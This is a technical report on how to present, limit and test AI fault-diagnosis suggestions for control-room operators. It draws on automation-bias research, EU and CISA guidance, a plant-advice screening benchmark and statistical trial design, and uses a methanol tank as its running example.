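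For the methanol tank, such a display could help an operator tell the two nitrogen faults apart. If the pressure is low and the controller is not opening the valve, the controller has probably failed. If the valve is wide open but no nitrogen flows, the supply is the more likely cause. An operator who can see both the valve position and the flow can quickly check an AI's diagnosis, even if the AI doesn't explain it.

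In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures, and separate displays showed what it was doing. This time the benefits did not appear. In the first two experiments, the automation had a smaller role and there were no separate displays for it, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

An AI adviser resembles both kinds of automation. It leaves the action to the operator, but its diagnosis may draw on the whole plant and often appears in a separate box, as in the formaldehyde experiment. The first two experiments therefore support showing operators the state of the equipment more strongly than they support adding a panel that describes the AI's reasoning.

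*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that additional information improved performance only when a recommendation accompanied it. A plant therefore can't assume that readings alone will help as much as readings shown with a suggested action. But people may follow a recommendation even when it is wrong.

### Whether more information adds workload

Showing operators more information gives them more to read, but it can also save them from having to look for it. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments that compared different amounts of transparency. More transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding mental workload when people supervised an automated system's work or responded to its proposals, much as operators respond to AI suggestions.

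The result is encouraging, but only one of the 17 experiments concerned nuclear power, while nine came from the military. Results also varied with the task, the kind of automation and how well designers had built the extra information into the main displays. An earlier review of five experiments had found a possible increase in workload, based on pupil size in one of them.

Eight of the 17 experiments used the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which has three levels, to decide what to show. In one experiment with a robot that accompanied soldiers, the first level showed the robot's current resources, the second its priorities, and the third how its actions would affect its resources later. For the methanol tank, the levels might be "nitrogen flow low", "controller has probably failed because the supply is normal" and "low-pressure trip in about 12 minutes".

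*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for Idaho National Laboratory, examined the tests of this model and found them unconvincing. Designers had put different information at the same level, which makes the experiments hard to compare. Effects on workload were either weak and not significant or limited to some parts of the workload measure. When tests are this inconsistent, a finding of no added workload may be partly due to the experiments' inability to detect it. The evidence gives designers no strong reason to hide the grounds for a suggestion to save operators effort, but it also doesn't show that operators can take in those grounds without extra effort during an alarm flood.

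### Two meanings of transparency

Skraaning and colleagues also note that engineers use "transparency" in two opposite ways. In research on operators, it usually means that people can see what the automation is doing and why. In fields such as computer networks and the remote control of robots, it means that the automation works so smoothly that people don't notice it. The report suggests using "apparency" for the first meaning to avoid confusion.

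A request to simplify AI suggestions can mean either, as two short messages for the methanol tank show:

- "Switch nitrogen valve to manual and open to 40%."
- "Controller probably failed: nitrogen supply normal, valve shut."

The first suggestion hides the diagnosis and lets the operator go straight to the action. The second takes about as long to read but names two readings the operator can compare with the plant. Brevity alone therefore doesn't make a suggestion easy to check.

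Unobtrusive automation can be a good choice. The report mentions fail-safe automation that runs in the background and leaves operators free for other work. Operators don't want a message every time a controller adjusts a valve. But the approach becomes dangerous when they have to step in after a failure without knowing what the automation has been doing.

The report's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that had two fatal crashes. Its designers made one automatic flight-control function unobtrusive so that pilots would not notice it in normal flight. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the function when the aircraft did not need it.

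It makes little sense to ask operators to decide on an AI suggestion while hiding the information they need. The same laboratory has developed support systems for nuclear operators that diagnose faults and recommend responses but leave all actions to people. Skraaning and colleagues write that a key question for such systems is how much of their logic operators need to understand.

### Emergency procedures on paper and on screen

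*Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that participants, unlike the nuclear crews, lost awareness as automation increased. They were 20 students of nuclear engineering and related subjects with no experience of running a plant, although the paper refers to them as operators. After three hours of training and at least three practice runs, they dealt with a simulated steam generator rupture, a fault that can release radioactive coolant.

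Each student used three versions of the procedures, in random order. One was on paper. Another showed the same pages on a screen, with links between them and to the plant displays. The third also brought up the readings and controls for each step automatically. The researchers froze the simulation once in each run to ask about the state of the plant.

| Compared with paper | Pages on a screen | Readings and controls brought up automatically |
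|---|---|---|
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 5 points fewer (not significant) | 17 points fewer |
| Performance score | 6.6 higher | 21.9 higher |
| Workload score | 0.45 lower | 1.06 lower |

Of the six parts of the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, only physical demand fell significantly. The most automated version seems mainly to have reduced the students' work of switching between pages and displays, and there is no clear sign that it reduced how much they had to think.

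Students were less aware of the plant's state with the most automated version. They noticed fewer of the important readings and were worse at predicting what would happen next, though their understanding of what the readings meant did not change significantly. Qing and colleagues suggest that students concentrated on the screen with the procedure and paid less attention to the other three screens. Participants in the formaldehyde experiment likewise looked mostly at the suggestion box and the control they had to adjust.

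Putting evidence next to a suggestion might reduce operators' commission errors but increase their omission errors if they look less at the rest of the plant. The experiment tested neither possibility because the procedures never failed.

The students lost awareness while the licensed crews appeared to gain it, but the two experiments differed in more than expertise. The students worked alone and answered questions about the plant during the emergency, whereas the crews worked together and judged the importance of readings afterwards. Either difference could have contributed to the opposite results, so they don't settle the dispute about professionals.

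### Whether results from novices apply to operators

*Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) summarises US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) research that tested whether novices can stand in for operators. In simulated control rooms, novices and former nuclear operators checked readings, watched for changes and operated controls. The novices could do these tasks, and their workload was similar to that of the former operators, with some differences in detail.

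The researchers had designed the experiments to make this possible. They chose tasks that people could do by following rules, and cut the number of controls on the novices' panels by 43% so that the work would be about as complex for them as work on the full panels was for operators. The similarity therefore doesn't extend to an unfamiliar fault on a full set of displays. It gives reasonable support for using students to compare the workload of two displays in routine tasks, but much less for using them to find out how often operators would spot a wrong diagnosis, which depends on knowing how the plant behaves.

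Expertise might help operators recognise an implausible diagnosis when they examine it, but it may not make them examine it. Qing and colleagues cite Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not overcome it. An experienced operator who has seen an AI system get hundreds of diagnoses right has more reason to skip the check than a student who has just started using it.

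The NRC's newer experiments also cast doubt on whether more automation means less work. Watkins and colleagues had participants act as reactor operators in a crew of three and follow emergency procedures. In one arrangement, the automation acted only after the participant consented, and in the other it acted unless the participant objected.

The second arrangement led to faster responses in some tasks, but it did not consistently reduce workload. Participants reported higher workload and more time pressure in some scenarios, particularly in the simpler tasks, possibly because they had to keep up with automation that did not wait for them. People who expected automation to be perfect also reported higher workload, and their performance varied more.

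If this pattern holds in plants, a system that acts unless the operator objects could give operators less time to check its decisions without making their work easier. A system that waits for consent avoids that time pressure, but operators can still consent without checking.

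## Design rules for suggestion displays and how to test them

Requiring an operator's consent protects a plant only if the operator checks the suggestion before consenting. Official guidance recognises this problem but leaves most decisions about the display to the designer.

### What official guidance asks

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published guidance on AI in industrial control systems with seven partner agencies. It lists operator cognitive load and AI dependency as separate risks. The load comes from false alarms, which distract operators and can lead to further errors. Operators who depend on the AI miss safety information when the AI misses it, and lose the skills they need to run equipment without the AI.

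For both risks, the guidance recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses, and to know what to do if the output is wrong. Staff should also ask for outputs that come with a clear explanation of how the AI reached them. For cognitive load, the guidance also recommends that plants monitor the AI by logging its inputs and outputs, knowing in which states it can fail, and comparing its false positives with the number of real events. The guidance says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

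The guidance barely covers how many suggestions to show, or their order, wording and timing. The most relevant part is a fictional example of a generator maintenance system, in which false alarms must be rare and alarms must come with enough context to act on. The guidance also lists overload and complacency separately, which obscures a conflict between them. Cutting false alarms to reduce operators' load may make them more likely to assume that nothing is wrong when the AI raises no alarm.

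Display standards give more detail but predate today's AI advisers. ISA-101, an American standard from 2015, recommends a hierarchy of displays, from process overview down to diagnostic detail, and consistent use of colour. NUREG-0700, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines for reviewing control room interfaces, has chapters on alarms, computerised procedures and automation, and its third revision appeared in 2020. Both help a designer fit suggestions into existing screens, but neither specifies how much evidence should accompany a suggestion.

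Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which concerns human oversight of high-risk AI, names automation bias. In the text that activemind.legal reproduces, the supplier must enable the people who oversee such a system to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly or if public authorities use them.

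Many plant advisers may not fall under Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, the listed uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, which leaves out a formaldehyde plant. The 2026 regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Its preamble excludes systems that only assist users or optimise performance, and lets the supplier determine a system's purpose. A setpoint optimiser therefore probably falls outside the definition. A fault adviser is harder to classify, since a supplier could call it assistance even if its failure would endanger people.

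Even where Article 14 applies, awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias. Many AutoCAMS students followed a wrong diagnosis even though they knew that their aid could fail. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Technical standards could fill the gap, but by October 2026 only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

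Designers therefore have to work out their own rules. The evidence for the eight rules below comes from separate experiments and records, many involving students or ordinary alarms, so it is uncertain how well the rules work together.

### Where suggestions appear, and how many

Suggestions and alarms should share one ranked list. In the formaldehyde simulator, advice appeared in its own blinking box, and participants had to decide whether to handle the box or the newest alarm first. In a shared list, a diagnosis can take the priority of the most urgent alarm it explains, while a suggested setpoint that saves a little steam goes to the bottom.

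This rule rests mainly on long practice with alarms. The main objection is that an alarm means a reading has crossed a limit, whereas a suggestion is an inference, and a wrong suggestion at the top of the list could push a real alarm off the screen. Suggestions therefore need their own symbol or colour and should never hide an alarm or lower its priority. Safety-critical alarms can keep a fixed place outside the list.

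The system should also merge suggestions that have the same cause and limit how many it shows. Repeats take up attention without adding information. Plant records show that similar measures can cut alarm rates by more than half, though they don't show that operators then catch more faults.

Merging alarms with AI carries a particular risk because grouping them is itself a diagnosis. If the AI attributes twenty alarms to a failed pump when two of them come from a leak, the display hides the leak. A heading such as "Pump failure: explains 18 alarms, 2 unexplained" would keep it visible, provided the AI flags the two that don't fit. Operators should be able to open the group to see every alarm in it.

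The limit should cover alarms and suggestions together, since the same person handles both. A console that already averages one alarm every ten minutes has no spare capacity under the alarm targets. Suggestions on that console should help with existing alarms instead of adding tasks. Anything above the limit can wait in a list that the operator can open.

### What a suggestion contains

A suggestion should first show the fault, the action and the time left, and keep further detail one step away. An operator needs these three items to decide what to do next, and every other line delays the decision. The formaldehyde experiment supports this only weakly, because participants who got condensed advice also got earlier warnings.

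People often don't take the extra step of opening more information, as in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues. The display should therefore show the evidence most likely to expose a mistake without requiring a click, though background can safely go behind one.

Each suggestion should name one independent reading that would confirm or refute it. This makes the suggestion easier to check, and in experiments with maze tasks, explanations reduced over-reliance when checking was easy. Displays that showed the activity of individual control devices also appeared to help licensed nuclear crews.

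The choice of reading matters. Suppose that when the methanol tank loses nitrogen, the AI gives a 90% probability to a failed controller and 10% to a failed supply. The nitrogen flow is low in both cases, so looking at it leaves the probabilities where they were. Supply pressure is more useful. Suppose it reads normal in 98% of controller faults but in only 5% of supply failures. The probability of a failed supply after a low reading is then

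0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 84%

A normal reading instead raises the probability of a failed controller from 90% to 99.4%. For each common diagnosis, designers can look for such readings in advance by asking what would look different if the next most likely cause were the true one.

The reading shown to the operator should ideally be one the AI did not use. Otherwise, one bad sensor could mislead both the AI and the operator. The number should also come straight from the instrument. A language model that writes the reading into its own sentence could make it up, a risk the CISA guidance mentions.

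The strongest objection is that operators can look at a reading without taking it in, as some AutoCAMS students did. Printing the expected value beside the live one might help, because the operator then compares two numbers instead of remembering what is normal. This has not been tested. A prominent reading could also draw attention away from the rest of the plant.

### Showing the adviser's limits

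The display should flag conditions that the model was not built or tested for, so that operators know when to check more closely. This rule is based mostly on reasoning and official guidance. CISA says it is vital to understand the states in which an AI can fail, and warns that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate.

It is hard for software to recognise a condition it has never encountered, and a detector for unfamiliar conditions will miss some. Operators may then take the absence of a flag as a sign that the advice is sound. A plant can reduce this problem by starting with conditions that need no learned detector:

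- The unit is starting up, shutting down or running at an untested rate.
- A sensor that the model uses has failed or is under maintenance.
- Engineers have changed the equipment or the feed since they last tested the model.
- A controller that the model expects to be in automatic is in manual.

Each flag needs to change what the system shows. During a startup, for example, the system could still show anomaly warnings but replace diagnoses with the message "Startup: no diagnosis available".

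The same display should show which equipment the AI doesn't monitor. When an AI covers most of a plant, the absence of suggestions about the rest looks like a sign that nothing is wrong there, which can lead to omission errors. Marking the unmonitored equipment on the overview display might reduce these errors by reminding operators what only they are checking.

The evidence for a coverage display is indirect, since the prescribing experiment showed the danger of silence but didn't test such a display. Operators would probably stop noticing a grey patch that never changed. The patch is likely to work best when it changes with events, for instance when a level transmitter fails and the adviser no longer covers a column. It can't show a gap in coverage that nobody has recognised.

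### Making operators think

When there is time, the system can prompt operators to enter their own diagnosis before it shows the AI's. Operators who have already examined the evidence can compare the advice with their own conclusion. But the experiments on forcing steps like this one gave mixed results, and people also rejected some good advice.

Delay is the more serious objection in a control room. A simple rule would be to ask only if the time left is at least twice what the operator needs to diagnose the fault and act. If diagnosis takes three minutes and the action one, the system would ask when a trip is 12 minutes away but not five. It should always let the operator skip the question, because the forecast of the time left may be wrong, and it should not ask about minor suggestions.

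Operators should also train with wrong advice and, separately, with missing advice. This training has better experimental support than warning them about these failures. In the AutoCAMS simulation, experiencing one kind of failure helped students catch that kind but did little to help them catch the other.

It is unclear how long this benefit lasts and how often operators would need a refresher. Training could also teach operators to ignore an adviser that is nearly always right, for example if half the suggestions in every exercise are wrong. Instructors should tell operators how often the adviser fails in the plant, and in which conditions.

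### A suggestion rewritten

A language model might produce an eight-sentence, 126-word message about the controller fault in the methanol tank. The wording and most of the figures below are invented.

| Long version | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| I have detected an anomaly in the methanol storage area (confidence 93.4%). | Cut, with "probably" in place of the percentage | The operator needs the name of the fault, and few plants have enough confirmed faults to justify the decimal. |
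| Nitrogen flow is 0.4 m³/h, well below its normal range of 3.9 to 4.0 m³/h, although the control is still in automatic. | Moved to the detail page | The flow would be just as low if the supply had failed. |
| This pattern resembles earlier controller failures, so the automatic pressure control has probably failed. | Conclusion kept, reason cut | The resemblance gives the operator nothing to check. |
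| If the pump keeps drawing methanol, the tank pressure will keep falling, which could damage the tank or cause an explosion. | Cut | A trained operator knows this, and the time left conveys the urgency. |
| At the current rate, the low-pressure trip will occur in 11.8 minutes. | Kept and rounded | A forecast from a recent trend isn't accurate to a tenth of a minute. |
| I recommend switching the nitrogen valve to manual and setting the flow to 5.6 m³/h. | Kept, with a range | Any flow from 4 to 7 is acceptable, and an exact figure may attract trust it hasn't earned. |
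| Less likely causes include a failure of the main nitrogen supply (4.1%) and a blocked line (1.6%). | Supply failure turned into a check, blocked line moved to a later message | A failed supply calls for a different action now. |
| Please continue to monitor the tank and consult the relevant procedure if necessary. | Cut, with a link to the procedure | The advice is too general to act on. |

The short version has 38 words:

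- Methanol tank: pressure controller probably failed
- Low-pressure trip in about 12 minutes
- Nitrogen supply should read above 5 bar. If not, start the backup and slow the pump
- If so, set nitrogen valve to manual, flow 4–7 m³/h

The live supply pressure appears beside the third line, which is above the valve instruction so that an operator reads the check first. At 200 words a minute, the long version takes 38 seconds to read and the short one takes 11, a difference that could matter in an upset.

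After the operator sets the valve, the message changes to "Nitrogen flow should reach 4 m³/h within 30 seconds. If not, suspect a blocked line." This lets the operator confirm that the action worked, a step the formaldehyde adviser left out, and gives them a second chance to catch a wrong diagnosis.

AI suggestions should use the same names as the plant displays and procedures. *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 59 reported events at Chinese nuclear plants from 2021 to 2025. About 43% involved a deficiency in the interface, and in those events the odds that somebody had also departed from a procedure were 2.35 times as high as in the others. With so few events, this difference could be due to chance, and the reports leave out confusions that operators resolved in time. In the study's simulator tasks,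 confusion over the meaning of displays accounted for 27.3% of the errors that the interface caused. An AI could add to such confusion by writing "N2 inlet regulator" for a valve labelled "nitrogen valve" on the screen.

A new operator may need more than 38 words, and can find the omitted lines on the detail page. If operators often open that page for one kind of fault, the designer has probably cut too much from that suggestion.

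### The display in an alarm flood

During an alarm flood, operators have less time for each message, and the plant is more likely to be in a state missing from the model's training data. The display should show less, but keep the information operators need to catch the model's mistakes.

| | Steady running | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions on screen | Up to three | The most urgent one, with a count of those waiting |
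| Efficiency advice | Shown when the operator is free | Held back |
| Alarms with one cause | Listed under the diagnosis | One line, with a count of unexplained alarms |
| Reading to check | Shown | Shown |
| Question before the advice | If time allows | None |
| Updates | When the advice changes | Only when the fault or the required action changes |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Flag beside the suggestion | Diagnosis withheld, with a notice that says so |

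The update rule addresses a problem seen during the cooling fault in the formaldehyde plant, where the recommended values kept changing and the box blinked each time. Recommending a range also helps, because a valve setting can stay within 4 to 7 while the ideal value moves.

The system could switch to the reduced display at ten alarms in ten minutes and switch back only below five, so that it doesn't flip back and forth around one limit. Everything that remains on the display should stay where it was, so that an operator who has learned to find the supply pressure on the third line doesn't have to look for it during an emergency.

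A display that reacts only to the alarm rate will sometimes miss overload, since a phone call and a single difficult fault can be enough to overload an operator. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the operator's state instead. The system, designed for nuclear control rooms, runs a computer model of human thinking alongside the plant to predict delays and confusion, and uses a language model to estimate the chance of human error. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the system restricts what the AI may do and requires human approval. This keeps the operator in charge, but it requires approval when the operator is least able to check the AI's proposed actions. During an alarm flood, withholding doubtful advice is probably safer than asking an overloaded operator to judge it.

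### Screening advice before it reaches operators

Engineers can find some kinds of bad advice without involving an operator. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, August 2026) presents a framework for testing whether the actions a language model recommends are admissible in a given plant. The model receives a scenario with the plant's state, its alarms, the relevant procedures, notes on which sensors to trust, and the limits of the model's authority. Software converts the model's reply into a record of the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence and the checks.

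Fixed rules and process simulations, not a second language model, then put the record through five gates:

- Is the record complete, and does it fit the plant's safety data?
- Is the evidence available, current and valid?
- Does the model understand the hazard well enough to justify the action, or else pass the decision to somebody who does?
- Do the procedures and the model's authority permit the action?
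- Are the predicted physical consequences acceptable over a period that the model can't shorten?

A reply that fails any gate gets no score, however good the rest of it is. A reply that passes all five gets the score

*A* = 0.15*s*₁ + 0.15*s*₂ + 0.20*s*₃ + 0.30*s*₄ + 0.20*s*₅

where *s*₁ to *s*₄ rate its quality on evidence, hazard, admissibility and consequences, and *s*₅ rates how useful it is compared with other admissible actions. The weights are specific to this release, and Misra and colleagues recommend reporting the separate results as well.

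The framework assesses the diagnosis separately from the action. An AI could correctly identify the failed pressure controller and then recommend a nitrogen flow high enough to overpressurise the tank. It would pass a test of diagnosis alone but fail this one because of the action's consequences. An AI that can't tell the two nitrogen faults apart could still pass by advising the operator to check the supply pressure, since "verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as proper actions when the evidence is poor.

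What the AI may suggest also depends on its level of authority. At the lowest of three levels, it may explain, prioritise and recommend checks, but may not issue an executable instruction to operate equipment. At the second level, it may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve. A one-click valve setting would need at least the second level.

The first release covers a stirred-tank reactor and a distillation column, both modelled by the same project, and includes no results for any language model. A verdict can be no more reliable than the procedures and safety limits engineers have entered. Misra and colleagues also state that the framework can't show how operators will respond to the advice, and that plants need separate studies of automation bias and alarm fatigue.

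Screening out some of an AI's wrong suggestions could make operators more likely to accept the rest. If screening removed half of the wrong suggestions, but operators accepted 60% of the remaining ones instead of 30% because they saw fewer mistakes, they would follow as many wrong suggestions as before. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, because screening will have removed the ones that violate a procedure or rely on a dead sensor. Screening is still worth doing, but a plant has to test the display with the screened suggestions that operators will see.

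### Testing with wrong and missing advice

The basic test is to put operators in a training simulator and make the adviser fail on purpose. A thorough test would include several kinds of failure:

- A wrong diagnosis that fits the first alarm, such as a failed controller when the nitrogen supply has failed.
- A right diagnosis with an unsafe action.
- Advice that was right ten minutes ago, before the plant's state changed.
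- A fault that the adviser doesn't report.

Some scenarios should contain no fault, and a comparison group should work without the adviser. Operators need to know, as they would in the plant, that the advice may be wrong, but not when. Afterwards, the experimenters should explain which failures they planted, so that operators don't misjudge the real system's accuracy.

Testers should count each of the four outcomes separately. The invented results below are for two displays, each tested with 80 right and 20 wrong suggestions.

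| | One-line display | Display with a check reading |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions followed | 78 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong suggestions followed | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| All suggestions followed | 90% | 77% |
| Right decisions overall | 86% | 87% |

The overall scores are almost identical, but operators using the one-line display followed more than twice as many wrong suggestions and rejected fewer right ones. Which display is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, which a single accuracy figure does not measure.

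For faults that the adviser misses, the test should separately measure how many the operators notice and how quickly, compared with the group that has no adviser. If operators with the adviser notice fewer, the adviser is causing omission errors, even if every suggestion it makes is right.

Asking operators about the plant can help explain the results. Both groups should get the same questions, and the person who scores the answers shouldn't know which group gave them. The formaldehyde study met neither condition, so its lower awareness scores are hard to interpret. At least one question should be about equipment that the suggestion doesn't mention, since an operator can answer questions about the suggestion by reading it aloud.

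### How many trials are enough

A plant might run 20 trials with wrong advice and find that operators followed none of it. That sounds reassuring, but if the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no wrong acceptance in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Wrong suggestions, none followed | Upper bound on the true rate (95% confidence) |
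|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If operators reject the wrong suggestion in all 20 trials, the rate at which they follow wrong suggestions could still be as high as about one in seven. Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly this upper limit.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but trials with the same operator aren't. If five operators do four trials each and the correlation between results from the same operator is 0.3, the 20 trials are equivalent to about 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.3), or 10.5, independent trials. The upper bound then rises to about 25%.

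Comparing two displays takes even more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20% in the share of wrong suggestions that operators accept, a plant would need to show about 80 wrong suggestions on each display. If one suggestion in 20 is wrong, to keep the test realistic, each display would need 1,600 suggestions, which would take 133 hours at five minutes each.

Planting failures more often saves time but changes what the test measures, because operators may check more once they have seen the adviser fail. An operator's response to the first wrong suggestion is therefore the best evidence of how that person would behave in the plant. Because each operator can provide this evidence only once, several plants with similar displays could pool their results, and a vendor with many customers is well placed to organise this. A single plant can still find serious flaws with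 a small test. For example, if seven out of 20 operators follow a dangerous suggestion, that is enough to show that the display has a problem.

### Testing over weeks

A one-day test is too short for operators to form habits with a new system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that advise people, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the advice.

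Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects by comparing people with different histories. The invented figures below give the share of simulator faults that operators handle properly in week six.

| History with the adviser | Faults handled properly |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Used it for the first time this week | 90% |
| Used it every week | 84% |
| Used it every week until now, but not this week | 74% |

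The immediate effect is the change on first use, here a gain of 10 points. The habituation effect is the further change with regular use, here a loss of 6 points. Together they give the global effect, a gain of 4 points. The skilling effect is the difference between operators who have just lost the adviser and those who never had it. Here it is a loss of 6 points, which would suggest that skills had faded. A one-day test would have shown only the 10-point gain.

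To measure all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning some people to have the adviser throughout and some never to have it. Others start using it at different times, and a further group stops at different times. They also show why switching the advice on and off at random from one decision to the next can be misleading. Someone who has had advice half the time brings some of the resulting habits to the unaided decisions, but is less used to the advice than someone who always has it.

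Their argument rests on mathematics and computer simulations, not on results from people. It also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout, which wouldn't hold if the vendor updated the model every month. The greatest difficulty for a plant is having enough operators. With five time periods, the design has ten groups, so 20 operators would make about two per group. A simpler trial, in which half the shift teams get the adviser and half don't, would estimate the overall effect more precisely but couldn't separate the effect of first use from that of habitual use. Randomising by team also makes sense because people who share a control room see each other's screens.

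Whichever design a plant chooses, it should analyse the scenarios with wrong or missing advice separately from the rest. Regular users may get better at handling most faults while catching fewer of the AI's mistakes, and a combined score would hide that decline.

### Monitoring the adviser in use

Once the system is running, the acceptance rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it shows very little about how well operators judge suggestions. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time. An operator who accepts 95% of its right suggestions and none of its wrong ones accepts about 90% overall. An operator who can't tell them apart and accepts 90% of both has the same rate. Similarly, a rise in acceptance could mean that the AI has improved or that operators have stopped checking.

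Other convenient measures have the same weakness. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned assistant for a control room at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Operators would mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The researchers would also count manual interventions per shift, hoping the number falls. But an operator fooled by a wrong suggestion may mark it as correct, and fewer interventions could mean either less unnecessary work or that operators have stopped stepping in when they should. The plan also includes measuring the time to diagnose a fault and giving operators questionnaires on workload and trust. These are useful but don't reveal unnoticed errors either.

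Monitoring works better when it is based on confirmed faults. For each one, the plant can compare the repair record with what the AI suggested and what the operator did, and count how many wrong suggestions operators rejected. It can also record faults that the AI missed, and whether an operator, an alarm or a trip revealed them. These numbers will be small. A plant section with two faults a week would collect about five wrong suggestions a year at a 5% error rate.

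Response times can give an earlier warning of complacency. An operator who accepts a four-line message after two seconds hasn't checked a reading such as the supply pressure, but a longer pause doesn't prove that the operator checked it. Regular simulator sessions with planted failures are therefore still necessary after launch, and a plant should repeat them when the vendor changes the model.

Before launch, a plant can also run the adviser for several months, logging its suggestions without showing them to anyone. This trial gives an estimate of the adviser's false alerts and missed faults under real conditions, and a record of how quickly operators found the same faults on their own.
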